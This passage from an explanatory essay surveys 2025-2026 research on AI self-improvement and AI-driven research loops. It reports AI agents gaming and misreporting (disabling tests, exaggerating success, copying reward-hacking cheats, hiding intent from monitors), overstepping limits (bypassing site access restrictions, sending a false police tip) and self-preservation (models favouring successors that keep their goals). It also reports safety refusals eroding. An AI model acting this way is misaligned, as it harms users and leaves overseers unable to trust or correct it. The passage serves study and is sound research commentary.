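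Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions on real websites that it should not have taken. In most cases, the model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. For example, it reached data behind an access requirement and got past the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier security incidents. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

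One case had more to do with ambiguous instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. The police site marked the tip as spam. Nothing about the case suggests that the model had a goal beyond producing a plausible example.

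The security incidents were more serious, but Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about their cause. It found that the models had pursued the assigned exercise recklessly, and saw no sign of other goals, coordination between agents or attempts to evade oversight. Researchers replayed the run from the most serious incident with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic was judging its own product, and it has asked METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently.

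In other case studies from 2026, Anthropic describes models acting against a user's instructions on a motivation of their own, such as protecting another model or influencing the result of an evaluation. Persistence doesn't explain these actions, because they did nothing to advance the user's task. The cases show that other motives are possible, but not how common they are.

Serious misbehaviour seems uncommon in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2% and severe exaggeration of success in about 2%. Some agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test and then quietly did so, which again looks like an attempt to finish the job.

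Persistence is less alarming than a drive because clear rules and an acceptable way to give up can reduce it. But finding persistence instead of a drive doesn't refute Omohundro and Bostrom, whose argument never required an agent to value survival or resources for their own sake. An agent that seeks a few extra credits only when it runs short is behaving roughly as they predicted, on a very small scale. The evidence counts more clearly against the stronger prediction that agents will seek survival or resources by default, since the agents in these tests usually accepted the limits even when a shortcut would have helped.

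### The choice that few tests offer

All of these jobs were short. *SysAdmin* allowed at most 25 turns per task, and Azarm and colleagues suggest that tests lasting days or weeks would give instrumental goals more chance to emerge. An agent that finishes in half an hour has little use for power it could only use next month, just as Omohundro's chess robot had no reason to rewrite itself with only 20 games left to play.

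Neither benchmark was built to let an agent choose whether to improve itself. The closest job in *Instrumental Choices* is the support-ticket job, where the agent could leave hidden notes for its future sessions. That job and the three others with few shortcuts together produced only 13 cases in 960 runs. Hidden notes would add continuity but wouldn't necessarily make the agent better at its work or at planning.

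Self-modification could also change the propensities that these tests measure. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite an earlier study by Mia Hopman and others, which found that agents schemed little in realistic settings but responded strongly to lines in the prompt that encouraged agency. A self-evolving agent could add such a line to its own prompt because the line helped with the task, and become more inclined to seek resources as a side effect.

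A fairly simple experiment could directly test why an agent improves itself. Suppose the invoice agent takes one minute per bill, and an hour's work on its scaffold would cut this to 48 seconds. The edit saves 12 seconds per bill, so the agent would recover the hour after 300 bills. Researchers could permit the edit without recommending it, then give the agent 50 bills in some runs and 5,000 in others. If it edited itself only when there were 5,000 bills, it would be choosing self-improvement for its usefulness. If it edited itself just as often for 50, a habit of tinkering with code would be a better explanation.

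## 2025 and 2026: whether improvement loops strengthen unwanted goals

An edit that helps an agent do its job may also change how it behaves when it has a choice. According to the old argument about self-improvement, an AI with a bad goal will keep that goal and get better at pursuing it. Since 2025, researchers have reported many self-improving agents that became less safe, but "less safe" covers at least four outcomes, only one of which matches that prediction.

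| Outcome | Example in the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Safeguards wear away | After a month of genuine bills, it stops checking for duplicates |
| A bad habit spreads | It marks bills as checked without opening them, then does the same with expense claims, and other agents copy it |
| It pursues an existing unwanted goal more effectively | It already tries to keep its recorded error count low, and each upgrade makes it better at hiding errors |
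| A new unwanted goal forms | It starts to want good ratings from suppliers and looks for ways to get them at the company's expense |

The argument predicts that an AI will get better at pursuing a goal it already has. If the AI formed a new goal instead, the preservation step would have failed, at least for the original goal. Safeguards can weaken and habits can spread even if the system has no unwanted goal.

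A habit and a goal can produce the same behavior in a single test but different behavior when the situation changes. Suppose the invoice agent has been paying suppliers early, and the company blocks early payments. The agent would just stop if paying early was only a habit, but it would look for another way to earn good ratings if those were its goal.

### Safeguards that wear away

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested four ways an agent can change itself: retraining its model, adding to its memory, making or collecting tools, and rearranging its workflow (the order in which it calls the model and combines the answers). They use "misevolution" to describe such changes when they have unintended harmful results.

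The study tested retraining with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding tasks and learns by solving them. Every model tested gave fewer safe answers to harmful requests afterwards, even though the self-made training data contained nothing openly harmful. The decline was gradual in two models measured every 10 steps over 200 steps of training. Another agent, which chose its own tasks to practice using a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

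For memory and workflow, the researchers compared how agents responded to requests for harmful code before and after they improved at ordinary coding. They then tried a simple repair, which was to add a warning to the prompt:

| Agent | Measure | Before | After | With the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refuses | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Produces the harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
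| Workflow | Refuses | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Produces the harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The workflow result can be explained without any change in the model's own tendencies. The improved workflow asked the model for three separate solutions and picked the best. If the model refuses 36.3% of the time and the three attempts are independent, all three will be refusals in 0.363³, or about 4.8%, of cases, which is close to the observed 5.6%. So a selection step that prefers any solution to a refusal could explain nearly the whole drop in refusals. Shao and colleagues did find that this step tended to choose the more detailed solution, which could also be the more harmful one.

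Memory could also cause sudden failures. In a simulation with 100 rounds of customer service, an agent's behaviour stayed stable for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. This resembles the start of a new goal, but the researchers didn't test whether the agent would seek ratings by other means. The result also comes from one scenario with ten test questions.

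In a related test, the researchers wrote the memories themselves. In more than 60% of cases, leading models then did what had earned good ratings in the past, even though it went against the interests of users or the company. One medical agent reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Without the memories, no model behaved this way. The test is good evidence that memories can mislead an agent, but it didn't measure how often an agent would collect misleading memories by itself.

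The results on tools look just as bad, but they show only that the agents had poor judgement about security. They can't show whether that judgement got worse, because the tests had no comparison with an earlier version of the agent. Across eight models, agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. When offered popular software with malicious code hidden inside, the best model refused to package it only 7.3% of the time. An instruction to check for danger before packaging raised the refusal rate to 69%.

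Repairing a retrained model proved harder. Extra safety training raised one Absolute-Zero model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its share before retraining. The extra training was light, so stronger training might do better.

### An agent that stops using its tools

The next case involves no harmful requests. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, trained small models to use a coding tool on maths problems, then gave them easy problems that they could solve without it. The model's weights stayed fixed, and each agent learned only from a record of its past choices and rewards. After up to five easy problems, the researchers tested it on hard ones:

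| Model | Tool use at first | Tool use at the end | Accuracy at first | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| The same, trained on examples of good and bad answers | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| The same, trained by reinforcement learning | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

The models with extra training in tool use started out more accurate than the plain model but finished slightly less accurate. A correct answer to a hard problem earned 5 points, and using the tool lost the agent 0.5 points more than reasoning alone. The model trained by reinforcement learning cut its tool use by 40 percentage points, which gained it about 0.2 points per problem, but its accuracy fell by 14 percentage points, which lost it 0.7. It ended up about half a point worse off per problem, which fits badly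 with Han and colleagues' description of the general process as a slide from trained rules into self-interested strategies.

So the agent kept using a shortcut from easy problems on hard ones, where it no longer helped. An invoice agent would make the same mistake if it stopped checking for duplicates after a run of genuine bills.

### SEABench and its paired agents

In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) ran each self-evolving agent alongside a copy that couldn't change itself, because a before-and-after comparison can't rule out that the agent would have failed anyway. The agents were personal assistants with access to a fictional person's emails, calendar, finances and health records. The self-evolving agents could edit their operating instructions, memory procedures or tools, but not the model's weights.

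The benchmark has 48 task sequences, one for each combination of three things the agent can edit, four areas of life and four kinds of harm. In a typical sequence, the agent first does five tasks that reward it for being quicker or more thorough. It then does five more, with self-editing switched off, in which the same behaviour could be unsafe. For example, an agent might learn to gather all the records for a medical appointment, and later get a request from an employer that calls for only a few of them.

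With three models, this made 720 safety tests:

| | Fixed agent | Self-evolving agent |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 257 (35.7%) | 340 (47.2%) |
| Failed on safety | 0 | 316 (43.9%) |

The zero results largely from the method. Das and colleagues used a search that rewrote each safety task up to five times, looking for versions on which the evolving agent failed and the fixed one stayed safe. This is a good way to learn whether such failures exist and what they look like, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are in ordinary use.

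A fairer comparison includes every task version the search tried, even those it discarded. On these, the evolving agents failed 1,105 times out of 3,435 (32.2%) and the fixed agents 833 times (24.3%). In 514 cases only the evolving agent failed, and in 242 only the fixed one did. Self-editing therefore made agents less safe overall, but it also prevented some failures. This comparison probably still exaggerates the difference, since the search was designed to widen it.

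Edits to tools caused failures most often, in 55.8% of the selected tests, compared with 38.8% for edits to operating instructions and 37.1% for edits to memory. One agent wrote a tool that hid private details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. In other cases, a rule such as "always do this in future" overrode an older safety instruction. These edits look like useful rules that agents applied too widely, and nothing in them suggests that the agents were pursuing goals of their own.

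Das and colleagues also used a monitor to catch failures by reading the reasoning of one model, Kimi K2.5. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only 54.8% of the failures that involved tools, because an agent's reasoning can be harmless even when the tool it then runs has the fault built in.

### Wear that builds up from round to round

Most of these agents improved for only a few rounds. The clearest evidence of accumulating damage comes from *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026). In self-distillation, one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a request plus an extra cue. The student sees only the request and learns to match what the teacher would have written. In the recursive version, the updated student becomes the next teacher.

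The researchers started with two 14-billion-parameter models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, and 20 harmful requests that both models handled safely. The cue was a harmless phrase such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". They then tested the models on 440 other harmful requests. In the version with the largest effect, Phi-4's compliance rose from 26% to 94%, and Qwen3's from 31% to 97%. Both models remained as good as before at maths and following instructions.

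This is surprising because adding either cue to a request does not make the original model more compliant. A control cue, "Do not help with my request", lowered compliance or left it about the same. Praise from a simulated user who welcomed the model's refusals still raised Qwen3's compliance, to as much as 64%. The problem was worse in larger Qwen3 models, across sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

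The effect depends on what the model practises on. Random harmless requests didn't cause it, but the researchers found particular harmless requests that did. They report each model's results from the training stage where it scored worst on safety, so the figures show the effect at its peak.

This experiment comes closest of all these to the compounding step, since each round's output is used to train the next. But the trait that accumulates is a willingness to do whatever a user asks. A model that answers every harmful request is dangerous if misused, but it is not pursuing an aim of its own, and it is if anything easier for other people to direct.

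### Cheating that passes between agents

A fault in one agent matters more if others pick it up. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this kind of spread in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions banned writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete.

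Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. A program labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some agents had cheated before there was anything to copy. A follow-up traced this to one sentence saying that code which passes the tests is accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty team record and no such sentence.

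Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that honest code can't. Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early. In one experiment, the number of cheats among 80 agents fell from 61 to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two. When the cheat was already labelled as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

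In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

In these results, cheating spread effectively but didn't last long without the record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. The models' weights never changed, so the agents were responding to what they had just read.

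Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so no company's models reliably avoid copying cheats.

Han and colleagues found similar spreading in a game in which eight agents chose whether to collude. Each colluder's money grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did, while agents that stayed out kept what they had. An agent that thought success more likely than not could therefore expect to gain by colluding. Collusion grew over three rounds when two or four colluders were enough, even among models trained against it. When six or eight were needed, early failures usually drove it down, often to almost nothing.

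One would expect agents to learn from results in this way, and it means that the direction of the change depends on the environment. How bad the behaviour was is also debatable, because in the run that Han and colleagues describe in detail, the agents colluded by sharing information.

### Traits that pass through training

Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat could do lasting damage if it entered a model's training data. Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking suggests it could, since training on coding tasks led a model to sabotage safety tools. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar result with much milder material. Models that had learned to game harmless scores, such as a measure of poetry quality, later expressed a wish for dictatorship or tried to evade shutdown.

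This is the best evidence that a new unwanted goal can form, because the behaviour appeared in situations unlike the original tasks. However, a model that has learned to cheat may act like a generally bad character, sabotaging in one situation and boasting in another, without working towards any particular result. Anthropic's study also used ordinary reinforcement learning that people had set up, and didn't include later rounds in which the model improved itself. A system that trained itself on its own successes could still run into the same problem.

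A model might also pass traits to a successor through data that seem unrelated to them. In the original 2025 experiment on this "subliminal learning", researchers told a model that it loved cats and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a second model on the lists. The second model sometimes became fond of cats too. If an unwanted goal could be passed on this way, a company that trained a new model on an old one's output would have trouble filtering the goal out.

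Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA is a training method that uses less computing power than full training because it leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The effect appeared only with add-ons of a suitable size, and it vanished when the researchers trained all of the weights. It also depended on the wording of the system prompt. In one set of tests, a model named wolves as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time before training. After training, it did so 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% of the time with no system prompt.

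These findings suggest that a goal is unlikely to survive many generations through subliminal learning, at least if each successor has full training. However, the experiments used small models and tested for a favourite animal, which is a much simpler trait than a goal. Nief and colleagues also couldn't examine OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where the original researchers had found the effect reliably.

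### Attempts to hold behaviour steady

If improvement can wear safeguards away, it may help to measure the change and stop in time. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, had Qwen3-8B revise its answers to 189 coding, maths and factual questions for up to 20 cycles each. After each cycle, software calculated a Goal Drift Index:

GDI = 0.38 × meaning + 0.12 × vocabulary + 0.21 × structure + 0.29 × distribution.

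Each term measures how far the new answers are from the first ones. The "distribution" term compares whole batches of answers. If the four distances are 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, the index is 0.152 + 0.024 + 0.063 + 0.087 = 0.326. The process stopped if the index passed 0.44, the answer broke too many rules, or quality seemed likely to fall back.

Quality rose by 18.3% in coding, 16.8% in maths and 3.8% on factual questions, and average drift stayed between 0.32 and 0.35. All 170 rule violations were in the factual answers, and most involved made-up information.

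The result shows less than the index's name suggests. Sahoo and colleagues ran no comparison without the safeguards, so we don't know how much drift they prevented. Drift was also low partly because the process stops when it gets too high. The process changed only the model's answers, not the model itself. And the index measures how different an answer looks, which may have little to do with goals. The invoice agent's score would rise if it rewrote a payment report as a table, but would hardly move if it changed only the payee's account number. Sahoo and colleagues also note that the method can't detect a problem that was there from the start.

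### Loops that aim at safety

An improvement loop that selects for safety can also make a model safer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, power-seeking and reward hacking. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip, and shared the scores. The rules prevented them from copying answers from a stronger model or seriously damaging the target model's general ability.

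All ten behaviours became less common. The improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents' best methods also beat proposals from 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems the researchers attempted. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could try roughly 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers couldn't refine their ideas after submitting them.

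About three quarters of the agents' methods trained a model partly on its own output, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did. This kind of training weakened safeguards in the recursive self-distillation experiment but strengthened them in the agents' experiment. The difference is probably that the agents kept only what improved results on several safety tests, while the self-distillation included no safety check. So an improvement loop doesn't favour bad behaviour in general.

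The researchers also tried the method on a model slightly more capable than the one doing the work. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, Claude Sonnet 5 raised an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65% on a simulated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This gives some support to the idea that each generation could help align the next, but it was a single step, and the score covers only the ten behaviours the agent was trying to improve.

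A monitor found cheating in 39 of the automated researchers' 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in case it scored higher by luck, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the cheating led to a reported result, though an agent that tried harder to hide it might have got further.

The main limit is that people already knew how to measure these failures. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the gains would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. They expect some failures to appear only in work that lasts for days, where each experiment takes far longer, so progress on safety could fall behind progress on capability. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AIs doing research that is hard to check might produce a convincing case that a successor is safe, with errors that neither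 they nor people notice. This could happen even if no AI were trying to deceive anyone.

### A lasting goal that grows stronger

None of these experiments showed a system pursuing the same unwanted goal better after each of several rounds of self-improvement. The evidence that safeguards weaken is strong, since several teams found this with different models and methods. The evidence that cheating spreads is also strong, at least among agents that share their work. But neither finding shows that improvement strengthens whatever goal a system has.

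The closest evidence that training can make an AI pursue an unwanted goal more effectively is a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, which Vaid describes. A monitor that read a model's reasoning could detect cheating on coding tasks. When the researchers tried to remove the cheating by making the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, heavily trained agents kept cheating but stopped revealing their intentions, which made them harder to catch. However, the unwanted behaviour was a habit of cheating on tests, and people, not the AI, ran the training.

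Other work suggests that a goal can at least persist. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers gave agents misaligned instructions, and the agents passed the misalignment on to later sessions in 58% of runs. This result gives no sign that the goal grew stronger.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, looked at what might lead a model to shape its successor. They trained five models on short statements about what the word "I" refers to, such as the model's weights, its family of models or its goal. Although the statements contained no wishes or plans, the models became more protective of whatever they had learned to identify with, and several versions tended to build a successor as a continuation of themselves when they had the chance.

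Models trained to identify with their goal became 46 percentage points more likely to rank it first among the things a new copy should inherit, but only 8 points more likely to reject a plan to replace that goal. The models made these choices in written scenarios. This is still a plausible route to goal preservation, because a model might also come to identify with its goal from ordinary text about AI.

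The lack of direct evidence is only mildly reassuring. Most of the loops were short, and many of the models were small. The tests mainly counted refusals, leaks and cheating, so they would reveal little about a goal that an agent pursued by legitimate means. A better experiment would give an agent a known unwanted goal, let it improve itself on unrelated work for many rounds, and then measure how well it pursued the goal in unfamiliar situations. The experiment would also need a second agent without the goal, to distinguish stronger pursuit of the goal from a general gain in skill.

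*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise treats it as an open question whether goals and constraints last through many successive updates. It adds that any guarantee must be rechecked whenever the system changes how it improves itself.

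## 2026: AI systems that help to build their successors

Inside AI companies, each generation of models now helps to build the next. This loop is much slower than a program that edits its own scaffold, and people take part in every round, but it produces a new model and not just new code around an old one. At Anthropic, it runs roughly like this:

1. People decide what to work on.
2. AI agents write most of the code, run experiments and report the results.
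3. People choose which results to trust and which changes to keep.
4. The company trains and tests a new model.
5. Staff use the new model in their own work, sometimes before its release.

### What people hand over first

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Claude can also complete longer tasks than it used to. The usual measure is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes in about half of its attempts. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could manage software tasks of about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of twelve hours, eight times as long.

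Models do best where somebody else has set the goal:

| Part of the work | Result | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Make a small training program run faster | 52 times faster in April 2026, up from 3 times in May 2025. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times | The goal and the tests for correctness |
| Find out how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one | Agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% in about a week | The problem and the scoring rules |
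| Pick the next step in a research session | The model's choice was better in 64% of 129 cases where the researcher had taken a detour, but in only about 20% of 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well | The investigation itself |
| Decide which problems are worth solving | Models remain far behind people | The decision |

People have delegated execution first and are leaving the choice of goals until last, partly because execution is easier to check. Tests can show whether a program works and runs faster. Anthropic also reports that the rate at which its staff correct Claude or take over in the middle of a task has fallen steadily for a year.

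This delegation goes with a rise in agency. A model needs more planning and flexibility for a twelve-hour task than for writing a single function on request, because it has to notice when an approach has failed and try another. It doesn't need goals beyond the task. Even a model that chose research problems would be choosing instrumental goals, possibly to serve the company's aims. But it would have far more influence over its successor than a model that only carries out experiments.

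Companies have a reason to hand over those choices too, because the work left to people limits how fast the whole job can go. Suppose people do 5% of the work on a new model and AI does the other 95% ten times faster than people could. The job then takes 0.05 + 0.095 = 0.145 of the original time, which is about seven times faster, and the people's 5% takes up about a third of that time. Anthropic has already run into this problem with code review, because Claude can write code faster than people can check it.

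Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In METR's *Notes* (July 2026), Thomas Kwa suggests that AI code may be more than twice as long for the same function, and that some of it is low-value code nobody would have written before. For example, if an engineer goes from 1,000 lines a day to 8,000, but the extra 7,000 lines are each worth a tenth as much, the work is worth 1.7 times what it was. Kwa still argues that coding agents have plausibly more than doubled what individual researchers at Anthropic get done.

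### A doubling of the pace

A more direct test is whether the models themselves are improving faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They used an index that combines scores on many benchmarks and compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth over the previous year and a half.

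The index had grown 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates of 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Perhaps Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without that added help from AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, though it thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

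Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. This is a serious gap because METR's conclusion that there is no obvious obstacle to further acceleration depends on that analysis.

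The estimate also relies on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company meets if capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concludes from the published version that Anthropic has already crossed the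 threshold for dramatically accelerated progress (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has such a loop. Willison (2026) links to the company's own account of how AI is speeding up its research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter most for AI research are getting harder to measure. These loops may therefore become harder to measure too.

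METR's estimate is fairly good evidence that AI is helping to make more skilled AI. It is weaker evidence about agency, because it covers tasks that people had clearly specified.

### When gains compound

A company can double its pace without starting a loop that feeds itself. For example, a better coding assistant might speed up every project by the same amount and then stop improving. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, offers a way to tell the difference. Burtsev defines a reproduction number, much like the number of people that each patient infects in an epidemic:

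R = χa/σ.

Here a is how strongly a small gain in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research. χ is the share of that gain left after losses in review, testing and training. σ is how quickly research gets harder as capability rises. If a is 2, χ is 0.6 and σ is 1.5, then R is 2 × 0.6/1.5 = 0.8. If the company loses less of the gain and χ rises to 0.9, R becomes 1.2.

Suppose a new training method makes a model 10% better at research than it would otherwise have been. In a simplified version of the model, the lead that it passes on changes like this:

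| Development cycles later | Lead if R = 0.8 | Lead if R = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 8% | 12% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 17.3% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 24.9% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 61.9% |

The formula describes small changes, so the last figure is only a rough guide. Progress can continue even as a lead fades. With R at 0.8, the company's models could still improve quickly because it keeps buying chips and hiring people, while with R at 1.2 the effect might at first be too small to notice. Researchers therefore can't tell whether R is above 1 from the pace of progress or from METR's figure of 1.9. They would have to measure the feedback and the rising difficulty over several cycles.

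In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the product of the elasticities around the loop has a closely related threshold of 1. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss that model in a July 2026 note for METR, along with whether the feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. Burtsev reached the threshold separately, by asking whether a small lead grows or fades when each improvement takes time to lead to better research. In either case, crossing the threshold doesn't imply endless growth, because R can fall again.

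How fast a lead can grow in a year depends on how long each cycle takes. If R is 1.2 and each cycle takes six months, a lead can grow by at most 44% in a year, because 1.2² = 1.44. With two-month cycles it could almost triple, because 1.2⁶ is about 3. Extra chips and researchers can bring the company closer to this limit, but only a shorter cycle can raise it.

Rising difficulty can end the compounding altogether. In one version of the model, σ = β/(X − x), where x is present capability, X is the limit of the current approach to AI, and β sets how steeply difficulty rises. Suppose χa stays at 3, β is 2 and X is 1:

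| Position | σ | R |
|---|---|---|
| At the start (x = 0) | 2 | 1.5 |
| A third of the way to the limit | 3 | 1 |
| Halfway to the limit | 4 | 0.75 |
| The same capability, after a discovery moves the limit to 2 | 1.33 | 2.25 |

So a loop can compound for a while, fade as good ideas run short, and start again after a breakthrough. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) likewise expect that frictions would eventually turn runaway growth into an S-curve, but they say nobody knows when those frictions will start to slow AI research.

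Cotra's estimates show roughly how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better algorithms. Suppose computing power used to supply 40% of the growth and algorithms 60%. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve about 2.7 times as fast to double the total, because 0.4 + 0.6 × 2.7 is about 2. Researchers also need computers for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally and the number of experiments stays the same, researchers have to work about 2.7², or seven, times as fast.

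Cotra's range for this step is four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the required speed-up keeps rising, and Cotra guesses it is now about ten times. Staff at Anthropic informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. The match is weak support, because people often overestimate how much AI helps them.

Several companies together can also sustain a loop that none could sustain alone. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7, and each passes on 0.4 of its gains to the other through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. If both start with a 10% lead, each gets 7% from its own work in the next cycle and 4% from the other's, for a total of 11%. A company that measured only its own loop would wrongly conclude that its gains were dying out.

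The reproduction number, R, tracks a system's capability but not the AI's agency. Burtsev measures capability by how cheaply the system, which can include people, completes a fixed set of research tasks to a given standard. A company could raise χ from 0.6 to 0.9 by giving its reviewers better tools or by letting the AI approve its own changes. Either change would raise R to 1.2, but only the second would give the AI more autonomy. Gains could therefore compound for years while people kept choosing the goals, or fade even as people handed over more control.

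### What "self" means here

Omohundro's argument describes a single agent that improves itself because doing so serves its goal. At Anthropic, the company decides to build a new model and AI does much of the work. The result is a different model from the ones that helped build it. As long as people decide whether to build a new model, it hardly matters whether an AI would hold back from building a successor.

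The compounding step does not require a single self, because a whole company can be the thing that improves. According to the preservation step, an agent will pass on its own goal, but a company of people and several models has no single goal to pass on in this way. The loop inside AI companies therefore supports the compounding step much better than the claim that bad goals survive and grow stronger.

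Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes a working group at an AI safety event in October 2026 that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. The members soon had to clarify the term. If it covers AI that speeds up some steps while people do the rest, recursive self-improvement already seems to be happening. The term might instead mean that people only supply the hardware and approve each step, while AI does everything else.

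Conitzer, a computer scientist, doubts that approval would mean much in that case. Judges setting bail may already hesitate to overrule a program that labels someone high-risk. People would find it harder still to overrule a far more knowledgeable AI's firm assessment that its successor is safe. A company could therefore formally require human approval and still leave nearly every decision to the AI.

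The group also disagreed because its members imagined different outcomes. The process might fizzle out. If it took off, Conitzer thinks people had one of three pictures in mind:

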